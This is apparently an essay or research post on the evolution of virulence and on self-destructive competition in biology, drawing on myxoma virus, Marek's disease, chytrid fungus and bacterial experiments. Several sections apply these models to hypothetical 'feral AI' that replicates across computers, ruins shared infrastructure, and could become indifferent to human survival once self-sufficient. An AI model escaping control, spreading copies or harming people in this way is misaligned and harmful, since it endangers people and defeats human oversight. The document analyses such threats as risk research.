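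Biologists often compare strains by their basic reproduction number, R0. This is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when every other host is susceptible. In the model that Roy Anderson and Robert May made standard,

R0 = βN/(μ + α + γ)

N is the density of susceptible hosts. The transmission coefficient, β, combines how often hosts meet with the chance that a meeting passes on the infection, so βN is the number of new infections per day. The denominator adds the daily rates at which hosts die of something else (μ), die of the disease (α, the virulence) or recover (γ). An infection therefore lasts 1/(μ + α + γ) days on average, and R0 is βN multiplied by this duration.

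If α could change on its own, selection would favour harmlessness, because a lower α makes infections last longer. But a virus spreads by copying itself inside the host, which damages the host. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* credits Anderson and May with the idea that a parasite therefore faces a trade-off between transmitting faster and keeping its host alive longer.

Suppose that transmission rises with the square root of virulence, so that β = b√α, where b is a constant. A strain that kills four times as fast then transmits twice as fast. To find the virulence that gives the highest R0, take the logarithm of R0 and differentiate with respect to α:

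d(ln R0)/dα = 1/(2α) − 1/(μ + α + γ)

This is zero when 2α = μ + α + γ, or α = μ + γ. Below that point, extra virulence gains more in transmission than it costs in shorter infections. Above it, the cost is larger. With μ + γ set at 0.1 per day and bN at 2, three strains compare as follows:

| Virulence α (per day) | New infections per day | Average length of infection | Infected hosts killed by the disease | R0 |
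|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 9.1 days | 9% | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 5.0 days | 50% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.9 days | 91% | 1.8 |

The strain that kills half its hosts replaces both the milder and the deadlier strain. A harmless strain would not spread in this example. If every strain also had some transmission that did no damage, selection would favour a lower α, but not zero, because the square-root curve is so steep near zero that a little virulence adds a lot of transmission.

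An intermediate level of harm can still kill most hosts. If β rises with α to the power c, where c is between 0 and 1, the most successful strain kills a fraction c of the hosts it infects, so if c is 0.9, nine in ten die. If β rises in a straight line with α, R0 has no peak and selection favours the deadliest strain possible, as *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* notes. The best α also rises with μ, because a strain loses less by killing hosts that will soon die of something else.

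Selection in the model does not favour harm itself. *Assessing the risk of vaccine-driven virulence evolution in SARS-CoV-2* points out that virulence alone never helps a pathogen and is at best neutral, for example when the host dies after it is no longer infectious. Virulence evolves because it is correlated with transmission, which selection does favour.

The strain with the highest R0 wins only under simplifying assumptions set out in *Death is overrated*, one of which is that strains do not share a host. If they do, a slow strain gains little by sparing the host, because a faster one may kill it anyway. The evidence for the trade-off is decent but uneven. In *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen*, bacterial isolates that caused worse eye swelling also spread faster to uninfected animals. But *The roles of environmental variation and parasite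 survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compared 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment and found no common relationship between virulence and transmission.

### Myxoma virus in Australian rabbits

The best-known test of these ideas began in 1950, when researchers in Australia released myxoma virus, a South American virus, to control the European rabbits that were ruining crops and pasture. Mosquitoes carried it from rabbit to rabbit on their mouthparts. The released strain killed 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, according to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022). Within months it had killed at least tens of millions of rabbits, and some local populations lost 99% to 100% of their rabbits.

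Slightly milder strains soon replaced the original strain, which killed a rabbit in about 10 to 12 days and so left mosquitoes little time to pick it up. The first replacements still killed 90% or more of infected rabbits, but more slowly. Researchers sorted virus samples into five grades by infecting small groups of laboratory rabbits, and for the next 30 years most samples belonged to grade 3, which killed between 70% and 95%. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* reports that when researchers later released another highly lethal strain, the strains already in the field outcompeted it.

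Transmission experiments explain why. Grade 4 viruses, which killed 50% to 70% of laboratory rabbits, spread best by mosquito because the skin stayed highly infectious for a long time. Grade 1 viruses killed rabbits too early to spread as well, while the grade 5 virus in the experiment spread poorly, probably because the rabbits' immune systems soon controlled it. In a separate experiment with fleas, rabbits that stayed ill for several weeks and then died passed on the most virus, and survivors were relatively poor sources. A strain could therefore lose transmission if its host either died or recovered, much as α and γ both shorten infections in the model.

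The mosquito results suggest we should see grade 4 in the field, not grade 3. The difference probably arose because wild rabbits were evolving too. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers tested young rabbits from successive generations against the same strain, and the share that died fell from 90% to 26% in seven years. Resistant rabbits control a mild virus quickly, so a harsher one does better in them. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) combined trials spanning 45 years and found that resistance rose rapidly for a decade, levelled off, and rose again after newly introduced European rabbit fleas began to spread the virus.

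Later the virus became more dangerous again. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2017), in *Next step in the ongoing arms race*, gave laboratory rabbits with no resistance the original strain, samples from the 1950s or samples from the 1990s. Unlike the 1950s viruses, most of the 1990s viruses caused a highly lethal collapse of the immune system that resembled septic shock. They see this as the virus's evolutionary response to resistant rabbits. In their 2022 experiments, three of five viruses from around 2012 killed every susceptible rabbit within 13 days, and a fourth was nearly as lethal. The fifth was much milder, and five of the six rabbits given it were still eating and drinking on day 19. Kerr and colleagues also tested recent viruses in rabbits that turned out to be partly resistant, and found that the disease took the same form but was less often fatal.

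The virus did become less lethal, as Boudry would expect, but it went from killing nearly every rabbit to still killing most of them. Some lineages then became about as deadly as the original, at least to rabbits without resistance. Much of the relief for wild rabbits came from their own evolution, as the susceptible ones died and the survivors bred. One estimate put rabbit numbers in Australia's farming areas in the early 1990s at perhaps 5% of their former level. Resistance took about seven generations to build up at Lake Urana, which in humans would be well over a century.

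### Marek's disease and leaky vaccines

People can protect hosts much faster than that by vaccinating them. Some vaccines stop a pathogen from spreading, but "leaky" vaccines keep the host alive while still letting it catch the pathogen and pass it on. *The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions* uses the trade-off to explain the risk: a strain can exploit a host protected by a leaky vaccine more heavily with less chance of killing it, so the most successful strain may be a more virulent one.

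Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, tested this with Marek's disease virus, a herpesvirus that causes tumours and paralysis in chickens. Every vaccine against the disease is leaky, meaning that vaccinated birds can still catch and spread the virus. Infected birds shed it from their feather follicles into dust, where it can remain infectious for months, and other birds breathe it in.

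In the first experiment, Read and colleagues divided 200 chicks into ten groups of 20. They vaccinated half the groups at one day old and, eight days later, infected each chick with one of five strains that differed in virulence. Among unvaccinated birds, the mildest strain killed 60% over two months, while the two deadliest killed every bird within ten days. Only a few vaccinated birds died, all late in the experiment and all from the most virulent strains.

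The deadliest strains gained the most from this. Unvaccinated birds died before they had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds shed less virus each day but kept shedding it for weeks. In total, they shed several orders of magnitude more of the deadliest strains than unvaccinated birds did, and more of those strains than of the mildest one.

A second experiment measured transmission directly. The experimenters housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated birds. When the infected birds were unvaccinated and carried one of the two deadliest strains, they all died within ten days and none of their companions caught the virus. When the infected birds had been vaccinated, they lived for 30 days or more, and all their companions became infected and died.

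A third strain in this experiment was only slightly less virulent. It took a day longer to kill half of the unvaccinated birds and six days longer to kill them all. In that time the birds shed about 100 times as much virus, and the strain reached every companion bird even without a vaccine. Selection can therefore limit virulence only slightly, since a few extra days of host life were enough for this strain to spread.

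This doesn't prove that vaccines originally made Marek's disease more severe. The disease became much deadlier over the second half of the twentieth century, and farmers have used vaccines since 1970. But *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* points out that severe outbreaks followed the move to large, crowded flocks in the early 1960s, before there was a vaccine. Meat chickens also now live half as long as they once did, which favours virulence for the same reason that a high μ does in the model. Read and colleagues accept that the original cause may never be known, but they show that vaccination is enough to keep the deadliest strains in circulation today.

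The result may not apply to all leaky vaccines. *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?* (Bull and Antia, 2022) argues that the original theory relied heavily on one particular form of the trade-off. Vaccinating some birds can also protect their unvaccinated neighbours, at least in the short run. *Livestock disease resilience* describes an experiment in which unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill if they caught Marek's disease from vaccinated birds, apparently because they received a smaller dose. The vaccines have also greatly reduced farmers' losses, so the result is a poor reason to abandon them.

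For AI, it matters whether a defence limits the damage a replicator does or limits its spread. For instance, backups that keep an infected computer running while it sends out more copies of the malware would help the malware spread, roughly as leaky vaccines help the deadliest strains of Marek's disease spread.

### The amphibian chytrid fungus

Myxoma did not wipe out the rabbit, and its evolution towards lower virulence was only part of the reason. Infections also spread less easily when hosts are scarce. In the worked example, the best strain has an R0 of 3.2 at the original host density, so it stops spreading once susceptible hosts fall below about a third of that density. The deadliest strain in the table, with an R0 of 1.8, stops at a little over half. An epidemic can therefore end before it kills every host, even if the parasite has not evolved. This protection is much weaker when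 insects carrying the parasite seek out the remaining hosts, and it disappears when the parasite can live on other species.

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, causing the disease chytridiomycosis. It probably originated in Asia, and human trade helped it spread. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, attributed declines in at least 501 amphibian species to chytridiomycosis. They counted 90 of these species as confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. A second chytrid species caused one of the 501 declines. Among 292 surviving species with known population trends, only 60 showed any sign of recovery.

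The numbers are in dispute. Lambert and colleagues (2020) tried to reconstruct the strength of evidence for each species from the published data, and got a different rating for more than half of them. In many cases they found nothing beyond expert opinion. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) replied in *Response to Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"* that the ratings also drew on 454 references and that the critics had looked at only a few columns of the data. They added that many declines happened before anyone had identified the fungus. Australia's corroboree frogs, for example, declined during a drought, and research established the role of chytridiomycosis only later. The critics have a good case that outsiders cannot reproduce the count of 501. But they agree that the fungus has done great damage to amphibians, and even a small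 fraction of the 90 reported extinctions would show that a parasite can wipe out a host species.

Scheele and colleagues attribute the damage to the fungus's continued high virulence, ease of transmission, wide range of hosts, and ability to persist in the environment and in reservoir hosts (species that carry an infection and keep passing it on). According to *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus*, researchers have found infected animals in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species they have sampled.

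A wide host range weakens both selection for restraint and the protection that scarcity gives a host. Suppose a rare frog accounts for 2% of the fungus's transmission and more common species account for the rest. A strain that exterminates the rare frog loses only that 2%, so selection will still favour it if it spreads slightly more than 2% better in the other species. Those species also keep infecting the rare frogs, however few remain. Myxoma virus had no such reservoir in Australia, because the American rabbits that carry it with little harm do not live there.

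Most of the amphibian species known to carry the fungus have survived it, so Boudry's "almost never" still fairly describes the average case. The exceptions occur where the parasite can survive without the host it is killing. Boudry mentions a similar exception among predators, in which prehistoric humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He attributes this to human intelligence and technology, but it probably also mattered that the hunters had other food and so could keep hunting a species after it had become rare.

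### Dependence on the host as a source of restraint

Restraint evolves only where killing the host reduces the parasite's transmission. For now, a feral AI would face a similar constraint. It would run on computers that people power, repair and fit with new chips, so if it killed or disabled those people, its copies would eventually stop running.

How much restraint this would produce depends on which copies stop running. If a system ruins the company whose servers it occupies, and the servers shut down, the copies that stop are usually its own, just as a strain that kills a rabbit loses its own host. Selection then favours less harmful variants. But if the system brings down a regional power grid, less harmful variants on that grid stop too, so the harmful variant loses no ground to them. This is a case of overusing a shared resource. A system with copies in many countries would also lose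 little by ruining one country, just as the chytrid fungus loses little when a rare frog species dies out.

Harm that comes after a pathogen has finished spreading does not affect its fitness. Similarly, chips can run for years after the last factory closes, so a variant that wrecked chip production could keep spreading across existing machines for years before the shortage reduced its numbers. Selection does not act on future harm, so it would not remove the variant in advance, though a system capable of planning might avoid doing the damage.

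Dependence would also protect only some people. It favours systems that leave power-station crews, chip engineers, repair technicians and the people who feed and house them able to work, but it does not directly protect anyone whose work the machines do not need. In the worked example, even a parasite that depends completely on its hosts does best by killing half of those it infects.

If machines generated their own power, made their own chips and did their own repairs, the deaths of the people around them would no longer stop the copying. In the model, α would drop out of the denominator, while any advantage from harm would remain in β. Selection would then be indifferent to human survival. It would favour harm wherever harm helped a system to spread, for example by freeing land or electricity, and there would be no level beyond which more harm became a disadvantage. Where harm brought no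 advantage, it would be neutral.

People could still fight back, which in the model means raising γ, the rate at which infections clear. If they removed the most harmful systems fastest, harm would again reduce fitness. Boudry's other reasons for optimism also rely on defence. He expects arms races between feral AI and its opponents to continue without a permanent winner, and he wants docile AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. That argument might well be right, but it depends on how strong the defence is. The rarity of parasites that exterminate their hosts gives it little support, since that rarity is largely due to parasites needing their hosts to survive.

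The restraint could weaken even if machines became independent of people in only one place. A single self-sufficient site that kept sending out copies could act as a reservoir, just as frogs that tolerate the chytrid fungus keep passing it to species it is wiping out.

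## Organisms that destroy the environment they depend on

Herders who share a pasture can all suffer for what one of them does, as can programs that run on the same power grid. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the herders' problem famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. A herder who adds a cow gets everything that cow produces, but it leaves less grass for every herder's animals. Each herder therefore keeps adding cows until the pasture fails. People can prevent this by agreeing on taxes or property rights. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, ask how organisms that cannot negotiate avoid the same outcome, and how often they fail to.

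### A model of the commons

Suppose that n users share a pasture. A user that holds back has c fewer offspring, but the grass it leaves is worth b extra offspring, which all n users share equally. The restrained user gets b/n of this back, so it comes out ahead only if

b/n > c

Suppose an organism gives up c by restraining itself, and this produces a total benefit b shared equally among all n members of its group, including itself. The group gains whenever b > c, but the organism itself loses if c is greater than its share, b/n. Restraint is therefore good for the group and bad for the organism practising it when c lies between b/n and b.

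Suppose a user that restrains its use of a shared resource gives up 1 unit and produces a benefit of 10 units, split equally among all users. With five users, it gets back 2, so selection favours restraint. With twenty, it gets back only 0.5. If all twenty hold back, each has a net gain of 9. A user that then stops holding back gains 9.5, because it loses 0.5 in benefit but keeps the 1 it was giving up. Stopping leaves any user 0.5 better off, however many others have already stopped, so selection favours it even though users gain nothing once they have all stopped.

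This condition assumes many separate pastures, with offspring competing for places across all of them. If one pasture holds the whole population, unrestrained users also receive b/n without losing c, so they outgrow the restrained ones even when b/n is larger than c. For example, *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* models soil microbes that release enzymes to break down dead matter outside the cell, where any nearby microbe can absorb the food. In a single large, isolated population in the model, selection always reduces enzyme production until the population dies out.

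Restraint does better if its benefits go to relatives. With r as the relatedness between a user and the others on its pasture, the condition becomes

b[1 + r(n − 1)]/n > c

In the group of twenty, r needs to be only a little above 0.05. As n grows, the condition approaches rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. Neighbours count as relatives wherever offspring settle close to their parents. But relatives who live together may compete, which can cancel the benefit. According to Rankin and colleagues, selection favours restraint when individuals interact locally with close relatives but compete with the whole population.

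Private control of a resource also helps prevent its overuse. *Controlling excludability in the evolution of cooperation* (Dionisio and Gordo, 2007) traces the tragedy of the commons to users who cannot protect their own future use of something that can run out. A herder with a good fence bears all the losses from overgrazing, so n is 1 in the model.

### Partial and total collapse

Most tragedies of the commons in nature are partial. If every tree in a forest stayed short, each would get about as much light as it does in a tall forest and could put the resources it now uses for its trunk into seeds. But a tree that grows taller than its neighbours shades them, so selection favours height, and the forest ends up tall and less productive. Rankin and colleagues call this a component tragedy, because competition lowers the group's output without destroying it. In a collapsing tragedy, the shared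 resource disappears. For instance, Cape honey bee workers can lay their own eggs instead of working, and if enough of them do so, the colony fails.

Several things can stop a component tragedy from becoming a collapse. Extra resources are often worth less and less to their owner, as when a territory is already too large to forage across. Competition can also weaken as it reduces the population, because the survivors meet fewer rivals. Sometimes restraint directly benefits the individual, as when a meerkat on guard is the first to escape a predator.

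Only two of the published cases that Rankin and colleagues tabulate involve outright collapse, one in cheating microbes and the other a theoretical prediction about fish. That count is hard to interpret because, as they point out, a collapse tends to destroy the population that a biologist would have studied, so biologists mostly see populations that had some protection.

### Evolutionary suicide

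Evolutionary suicide occurs when a viable population adapts in a way that makes it unable to persist. Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, trace the earliest model to 1994. In that model, natural selection changes the foraging effort of a prey species threatened by predators until the species dies out.

Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give a simple model of overharvesting. Consumers eat a resource that cannot sustain itself below a certain density, as with plants that grow too far apart to pollinate one another. (Ecologists call this dependence on numbers an Allee effect.) When a new type of consumer is still rare, it grows at the rate

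r = esN − m − kC

Here r is a growth rate, not relatedness. N is the density of the resource, s is how intensively the new type harvests it, and e is how efficiently it turns food into offspring. Consumers die at a basic rate m, plus kC from competition with the C consumers already present. Because the new type is too rare to affect N, a higher s always makes it grow faster, so types that harvest more intensively always spread. As they become common, N falls for everyone. The population still settles at a steady level after each small increase in s, but once s passes a threshold, no steady level exists and the resource and its consumers die out together.

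In *Evolutionary suicide and evolution of dispersal in structured metapopulations*, Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2002) studied populations spread over many habitat patches and found that evolutionary suicide required a sudden transition to extinction. In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001) showed the same for a wide class of models.

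Evolution can drive the consumers extinct only if their population collapses suddenly at the threshold. If their numbers shrank smoothly to zero as s approached the threshold, so few consumers would remain just before it that the resource would be almost as plentiful as if they had never existed. A mutant beyond the threshold could not survive even in those conditions, so it could not spread, and evolution would stop short of extinction. If the collapse is sudden, the population is still large at the threshold and keeps the resource depleted. A mutant beyond the threshold can then outcompete the others in this depleted environment, even though a population made up only of such mutants will die out.

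A population count may therefore give little warning of extinction, since numbers in the model above can be steady right up to the threshold. Parvinen and Dieckmann also tried a version without direct competition between consumers (k = 0), in which the resource settles at a density of 1 if left alone but dies out if it starts below 0.125. In this version the approach to extinction is visible, because numbers begin to swing up and down, and the swings eventually carry the resource below its critical density. Consuming less at that point would not help, since the resource would keep declining even if every consumer vanished.

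Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, found an exception to the argument for a sudden jump to extinction. That argument assumes that a nearly empty world is easy to live in, but for some parasites it is no easier than a crowded one. People and animals look for mates even when mates are scarce, so a sexually transmitted infection can keep spreading at the same rate even as its hosts become scarce. In models of such infections, a parasite can evolve until it drives its host population, and so itself, smoothly to zero. This may happen even if the parasite becomes milder. Its hosts then live longer while infected, so more of the population is infected at any time, and if infection reduces fertility, there may be too few births to replace the dead.

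All of these results come from equations. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide occurs in many kinds of ecological model, but experimenters have studied it little. The first exception it lists is a study of bacteria that cheat.

### Cheating in *Myxococcus*

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that survives starvation by cooperating. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes how tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority become spores, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with cooperators.

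Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed cheating strains of bacteria with the normal strain and put the mixtures through several cycles in which the bacteria starved, formed fruiting bodies, and then grew back from germinating spores. Some cheating strains persisted, while others drove themselves extinct by spreading at the expense of the cooperators they needed.

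A made-up example shows how a cheat can keep winning all the way to a crash. Suppose that a cell's chance of becoming a spore is proportional to the share of cooperators in the mixture, and that a cheat's chance is always twice a cooperator's. If q is the share of cheats, the whole population makes 1 − q² times as many spores as pure cooperators would. Start with 1% cheats:

| Starvation cycles completed | Share of cheats | Spores made in the next cycle, compared with pure cooperators |
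|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 56% | 68% |
| 10 | 91% | 17% |
| 14 | 99.4% | 1.2% |

Cheats leave twice as many spores per cell as cooperators in every row, even the last. By the time spore output has fallen by a third, cheats are already a majority, and a few cycles later there may be too few spores for the population to grow back before it starves again.

*Myxococcus* strains can ruin a shared effort by harming each other as well as by cheating. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) starved nine natural strains from distant places in every possible pair. The cells of each strain cooperated well with one another and were good at making spores, but in most pairs each strain harmed the other. This reduced the total number of spores, in some cases to zero.

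Cooperators can also evolve defences against cheats. *The Limits of Our Explanation* reports that one laboratory population, after long exposure to cheats, evolved a cooperating strain that suppressed them, though nobody knows exactly how. In another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, cooperators produce cyanide, which cheats lack the enzyme to break down.

### Bacteria that acidify their surroundings

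A population can also poison itself without any cheats. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a neutral medium with 1% glucose. As the cells fed on the glucose, they released acids that lowered the pH to about 4, which *Paenibacillus* cannot survive. The cells began to die while the population was still growing, and after 24 hours the experimenters found none alive.

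To check that acid was the cause, Ratzke and colleagues varied the amount of phosphate buffer, which resists changes in pH. The bacteria always died with 10 millimoles per litre and always survived with 100. With 26, populations that started dense died within a day, while those that started sparse survived. When the experimenters moved a hundredth of such a culture into fresh medium each day, its numbers rose and fell because a crowded day led to a sparse one and vice versa.

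Anything that slowed growth could save the population. The bacteria survived when they had less sugar or when they were given a moderate dose of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt, even though these three substances normally kill bacteria. High doses still killed them.

Ratzke and colleagues tested 119 other soil strains for the same effect. They selected those that changed the pH most, and of the 21 whose results they charted, five died with little buffer and grew with plenty. Another four grew less well with little buffer, eleven grew about equally well either way, and one did better with little. So the effect is fairly common among bacteria that strongly alter their surroundings, but five out of 119 is a better guide to soil bacteria in general, and even that figure comes from one artificial medium. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* shows that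 bacteria can also die out by making their medium too alkaline, as *Pseudomonas veronii* does.

Ratzke and colleagues suspect that natural selection produced this behaviour. A cell that uses sugar quickly gains the whole benefit of its speed, while every cell nearby shares the acid, so a slower and cleaner cell would lose out. This explanation fits the commons model well, but they offer it as speculation, and an experiment that lasts a day cannot test it. To support it, an experiment would have to show faster, dirtier strains replacing slower, cleaner ones. *Burkholderia* bacteria provide some indirect support. They normally sense when they are crowded and change their metabolism in time, but mutants that have lost this sense poison themselves, so at least some bacteria have evolved a way to avoid the problem.

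Flask experiments also leave out other species. In *Co-cultivation rescues suicidal Paenibacillus amylolyticus swarms*, experimenters grew a related bacterium that kills itself in a similar way. After 72 hours, far more of its cells were alive if it had shared the plate with a second species, *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*, and the difference was linked to pH. In soil, neighbouring species may therefore remove some of the acid, which could allow a strain to go on producing it.

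### Viruses under local and wide migration

The commons model predicts that selection will favour restraint when the consequences stay close to the organisms that cause them. In 2006 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and his collaborators tested this with T4, a virus that infects and kills the bacterium *E. coli*. They kept bacteria and viruses in plates with 96 small wells, each holding a separate population, and used a robot to move samples between wells. Viruses could migrate only to nearby wells in one treatment and to any well in the other.

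Wide migration favoured "rapacious" viruses, which entered and left their hosts quickly. They beat slower viruses in any well where both were present, but wiped out the bacteria so fast that they produced fewer viruses in total. Local migration favoured "prudent" viruses, which infected less readily and did less harm. Later work traced the rapacious strategy to mutations in a single gene, so a small genetic change could turn a prudent virus into a rapacious one.

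With local migration, a rapacious virus that has killed the bacteria in its well tends to be surrounded by wells that its relatives have also emptied. With wide migration, it can reach and take over wells full of bacteria, including those where prudent viruses have left hosts alive.

Local migration alone isn't enough for restraint to evolve. Nahum, Harding and Kerr, in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, used three strains of *E. coli*. The producer strain made toxins that killed the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew the resistant strain, and the resistant strain outgrew the producer. Every 12 hours the experimenters diluted each well into fresh medium and moved some cells between wells. At the end they measured how well the resistant strain competed with its ancestor.

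The resistant strain evolved the most restrained growth when migration was local and all three strains were present. It became significantly more competitive when migration was wide, or when it lived alone, even with local migration. With all three strains present, a resistant strain that displaced the toxin producers too quickly harmed itself, because the toxin producers had been killing the strain that outcompeted it. When the resistant strain lived alone, fast growth had no such disadvantage, so local migration made no difference.

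Local spread does not always make parasites less harmful. In *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, Leggett, Wild and colleagues argue that selection in such populations favours low transmission. A parasite can keep transmission low by exploiting its host slowly, but it may also do so by killing the host quickly. The trade-off between harm and transmission described in section 3 therefore still matters when migration is local.

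### The rise of atmospheric oxygen

Cyanobacteria are the main example of a lineage that changed its environment on a planetary scale. These microbes evolved a form of photosynthesis that splits water and releases oxygen as waste. At first, dissolved iron and volcanic gases removed most of the oxygen by reacting with it. Then, between about 2.4 and 2.3 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation Event. The main evidence for this change is a pattern in sulphur isotopes that forms only when the air contains almost no oxygen, and that disappears from rocks of about that age. Some researchers think cyanobacteria had already been releasing oxygen for hundreds of millions of years by then, while others think it was much less.

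A strain of cyanobacteria could have released less oxygen only by photosynthesising less, and it would still have lived in the same air as other microbes. In the commons model, the loss from restraint (c) was large, and the benefit (b) was split among every microbe on the planet (n), so each one's share (b/n) was practically zero. Oxygen also harmed the cyanobacteria themselves. It interferes with the enzyme they use to capture carbon dioxide and damages the one some of them use to capture nitrogen. But they had or acquired ways to cope, and their supplies of water and sunlight did not run out.

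Popular accounts often call the event a catastrophe and the first mass extinction, but nobody knows how many lineages disappeared, or whether the losses were large enough to count as one. Oxygen could plausibly have caused extinctions, since it gives rise to chemicals that damage cells without defences against them. But the extinctions are inferred, because microbes from that time left few fossils that anyone can assign to a species, and lineages that died out have no living descendants whose genes could record them.

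Many lineages also seem to have survived. Microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud, deep sediments and the guts of animals, so oxygen took away much of their habitat but not all of it. Oxygen may have been present in patches long before it filled the air, which would have given some microbes time to adapt, and some genetic reconstructions suggest that a few bacteria were already using it. Oxygen may have done further damage by changing the climate. If it removed methane, a greenhouse gas, it could have helped cause the severe ice ages of the period, but the dates are too uncertain to show which came first.

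However many organisms died, the new atmosphere was not worse for life as a whole. Using oxygen to break down food releases far more energy than fermentation does, and nearly all animals depend on it.

### Conditions that favour environmental destruction

These cases suggest five things to check when asking whether selection will favour a trait that ruins its surroundings:

1. **Does the cost fall mostly on others?** A *Paenibacillus* cell keeps the energy from its sugar and shares the acid. The more users there are, and the less related they are, the smaller the part of the damage that counts against the variant responsible.
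2. **Do the users mix widely?** T4 evolved restraint when viruses could reach only nearby wells, and rapacity when they could reach any well. Wide mixing lets a destructive variant leave behind the damage it has done and reach places that restrained variants have preserved.
3. **Does the damage come late?** If harm builds up slowly or appears only past a threshold, a destructive variant can replace its rivals before the harm reduces anyone's numbers.
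4. **Is there a substitute for what the trait destroys?** A parasite with several hosts can exterminate one of them, as the chytrid fungus does with rare frogs. A full substitute protects the destroyer from its own damage, but it does nothing for others who needed the original.
5. **Is there no enforcement?** *Myxococcus* cooperators that suppress cheats make cheating less profitable. Enforcement has a commons problem of its own, however. As Rankin and colleagues note, if punishing is costly, individuals do better by leaving it to others. It is easiest to sustain when it costs little or brings the enforcer a benefit, as with worker bees and ants that eat eggs laid by other workers.

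A destructive trait does not need all five conditions. *Paenibacillus*, for example, had no substitute for a habitable medium and died within a day. But selection can lead a population to destroy itself only if the harm returns to the population and still fails to favour restraint. The first three conditions mainly explain how this can happen.

Selection can favour harm to another species under less restrictive conditions than harm to the environment an organism depends on. If restraint benefits only a species that the organism does not depend on, selection works against restraint whenever it reduces the organism's reproduction at all. The number of users, how widely they mix and how late the damage comes no longer matter. The harmful trait only has to give its carriers a reproductive advantage that the victims cannot remove. Cyanobacteria did not have to endanger themselves to make much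 of the planet uninhabitable for other microbes, and the claim that self-sustaining machines would remake the Earth likewise concerns harm to people, not to the machines.

Self-destruction is self-limiting, unlike harm to others. Rankin and colleagues suggest that species with severe internal conflict die out sooner, which would leave species with better safeguards against it. This process requires many separate populations, some of which survive when others destroy themselves. It does not remove a lineage that flourishes while harming another species.

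## Bodies and cancer: how competition among parts is suppressed

When microbes share a flask, the fastest-growing variant often takes over, even if this harms them all. A human body is a population of about 30 trillion cells, and a faster-dividing variant could take over there too, yet most bodies keep working for decades. Evolution has produced several ways of suppressing competition among an organism's parts. Some researchers hope that people could restrain AI systems in similar ways, and others think that humans and AI may become parts of a single organism.

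### Major evolutionary transitions

In a major evolutionary transition in individuality, things that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce as one unit. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into multicellular bodies, and solitary insects into colonies. Paul Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes fraternal transitions, which unite relatives, from egalitarian ones, which unite unlike partners. Multicellular bodies arose through a fraternal transition, while the complex cells of animals and plants arose through an egalitarian one, in which two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, merged. The bacterium's descendants are now mitochondria, which release energy from food and reproduce only inside the cell.

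The parts can still compete after a transition, but selection among wholes can outweigh selection among parts. Rainey reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in colour, one glowing green and one red. The green strain turned out to grow faster. The experimenters filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures. Every 48 hours they discarded half the wells and used each of the others to start two new ones, with about 100 cells apiece. When they chose which wells to keep at random, the green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they instead kept the wells closest to an even mixture, both strains persisted.

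People decided which groups left descendants in this experiment, as they did when they sorted RNA droplets by their glow. A natural environment can also determine which groups leave descendants. Rainey imagines a pond where microbes can reach the oxygen at the surface only by growing in mats around reeds. When a mat becomes too heavy and collapses, cells from another mat colonise its reed. The mats therefore reproduce, although their cells have not evolved a way to make new mats. Rainey calls this kind of outside help ecological scaffolding, and expects groups that evolve under it to develop ways of reproducing reliably without it. Models support this prediction, but the experiment with coloured bacteria did not reach that stage.

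### Bottlenecks, germ lines and fair meiosis

Most animals start life as one fertilised egg. This single-cell bottleneck makes the body's cells almost genetically identical, so a cell that gives up its own reproduction helps copies of its genes.

Suppose instead that k unrelated cells founded each body and contributed equally to it. Two cells picked at random from the grown body would descend from the same founder with probability 1/k, so their relatedness, r, would be 1/k. In a large group, Hamilton's rule, rb > c, then becomes

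b > kc

Selection favours restraint in a group with one founder whenever the group gains more than the individual loses. If the group has ten founders, its gain must be more than ten times the individual's loss.

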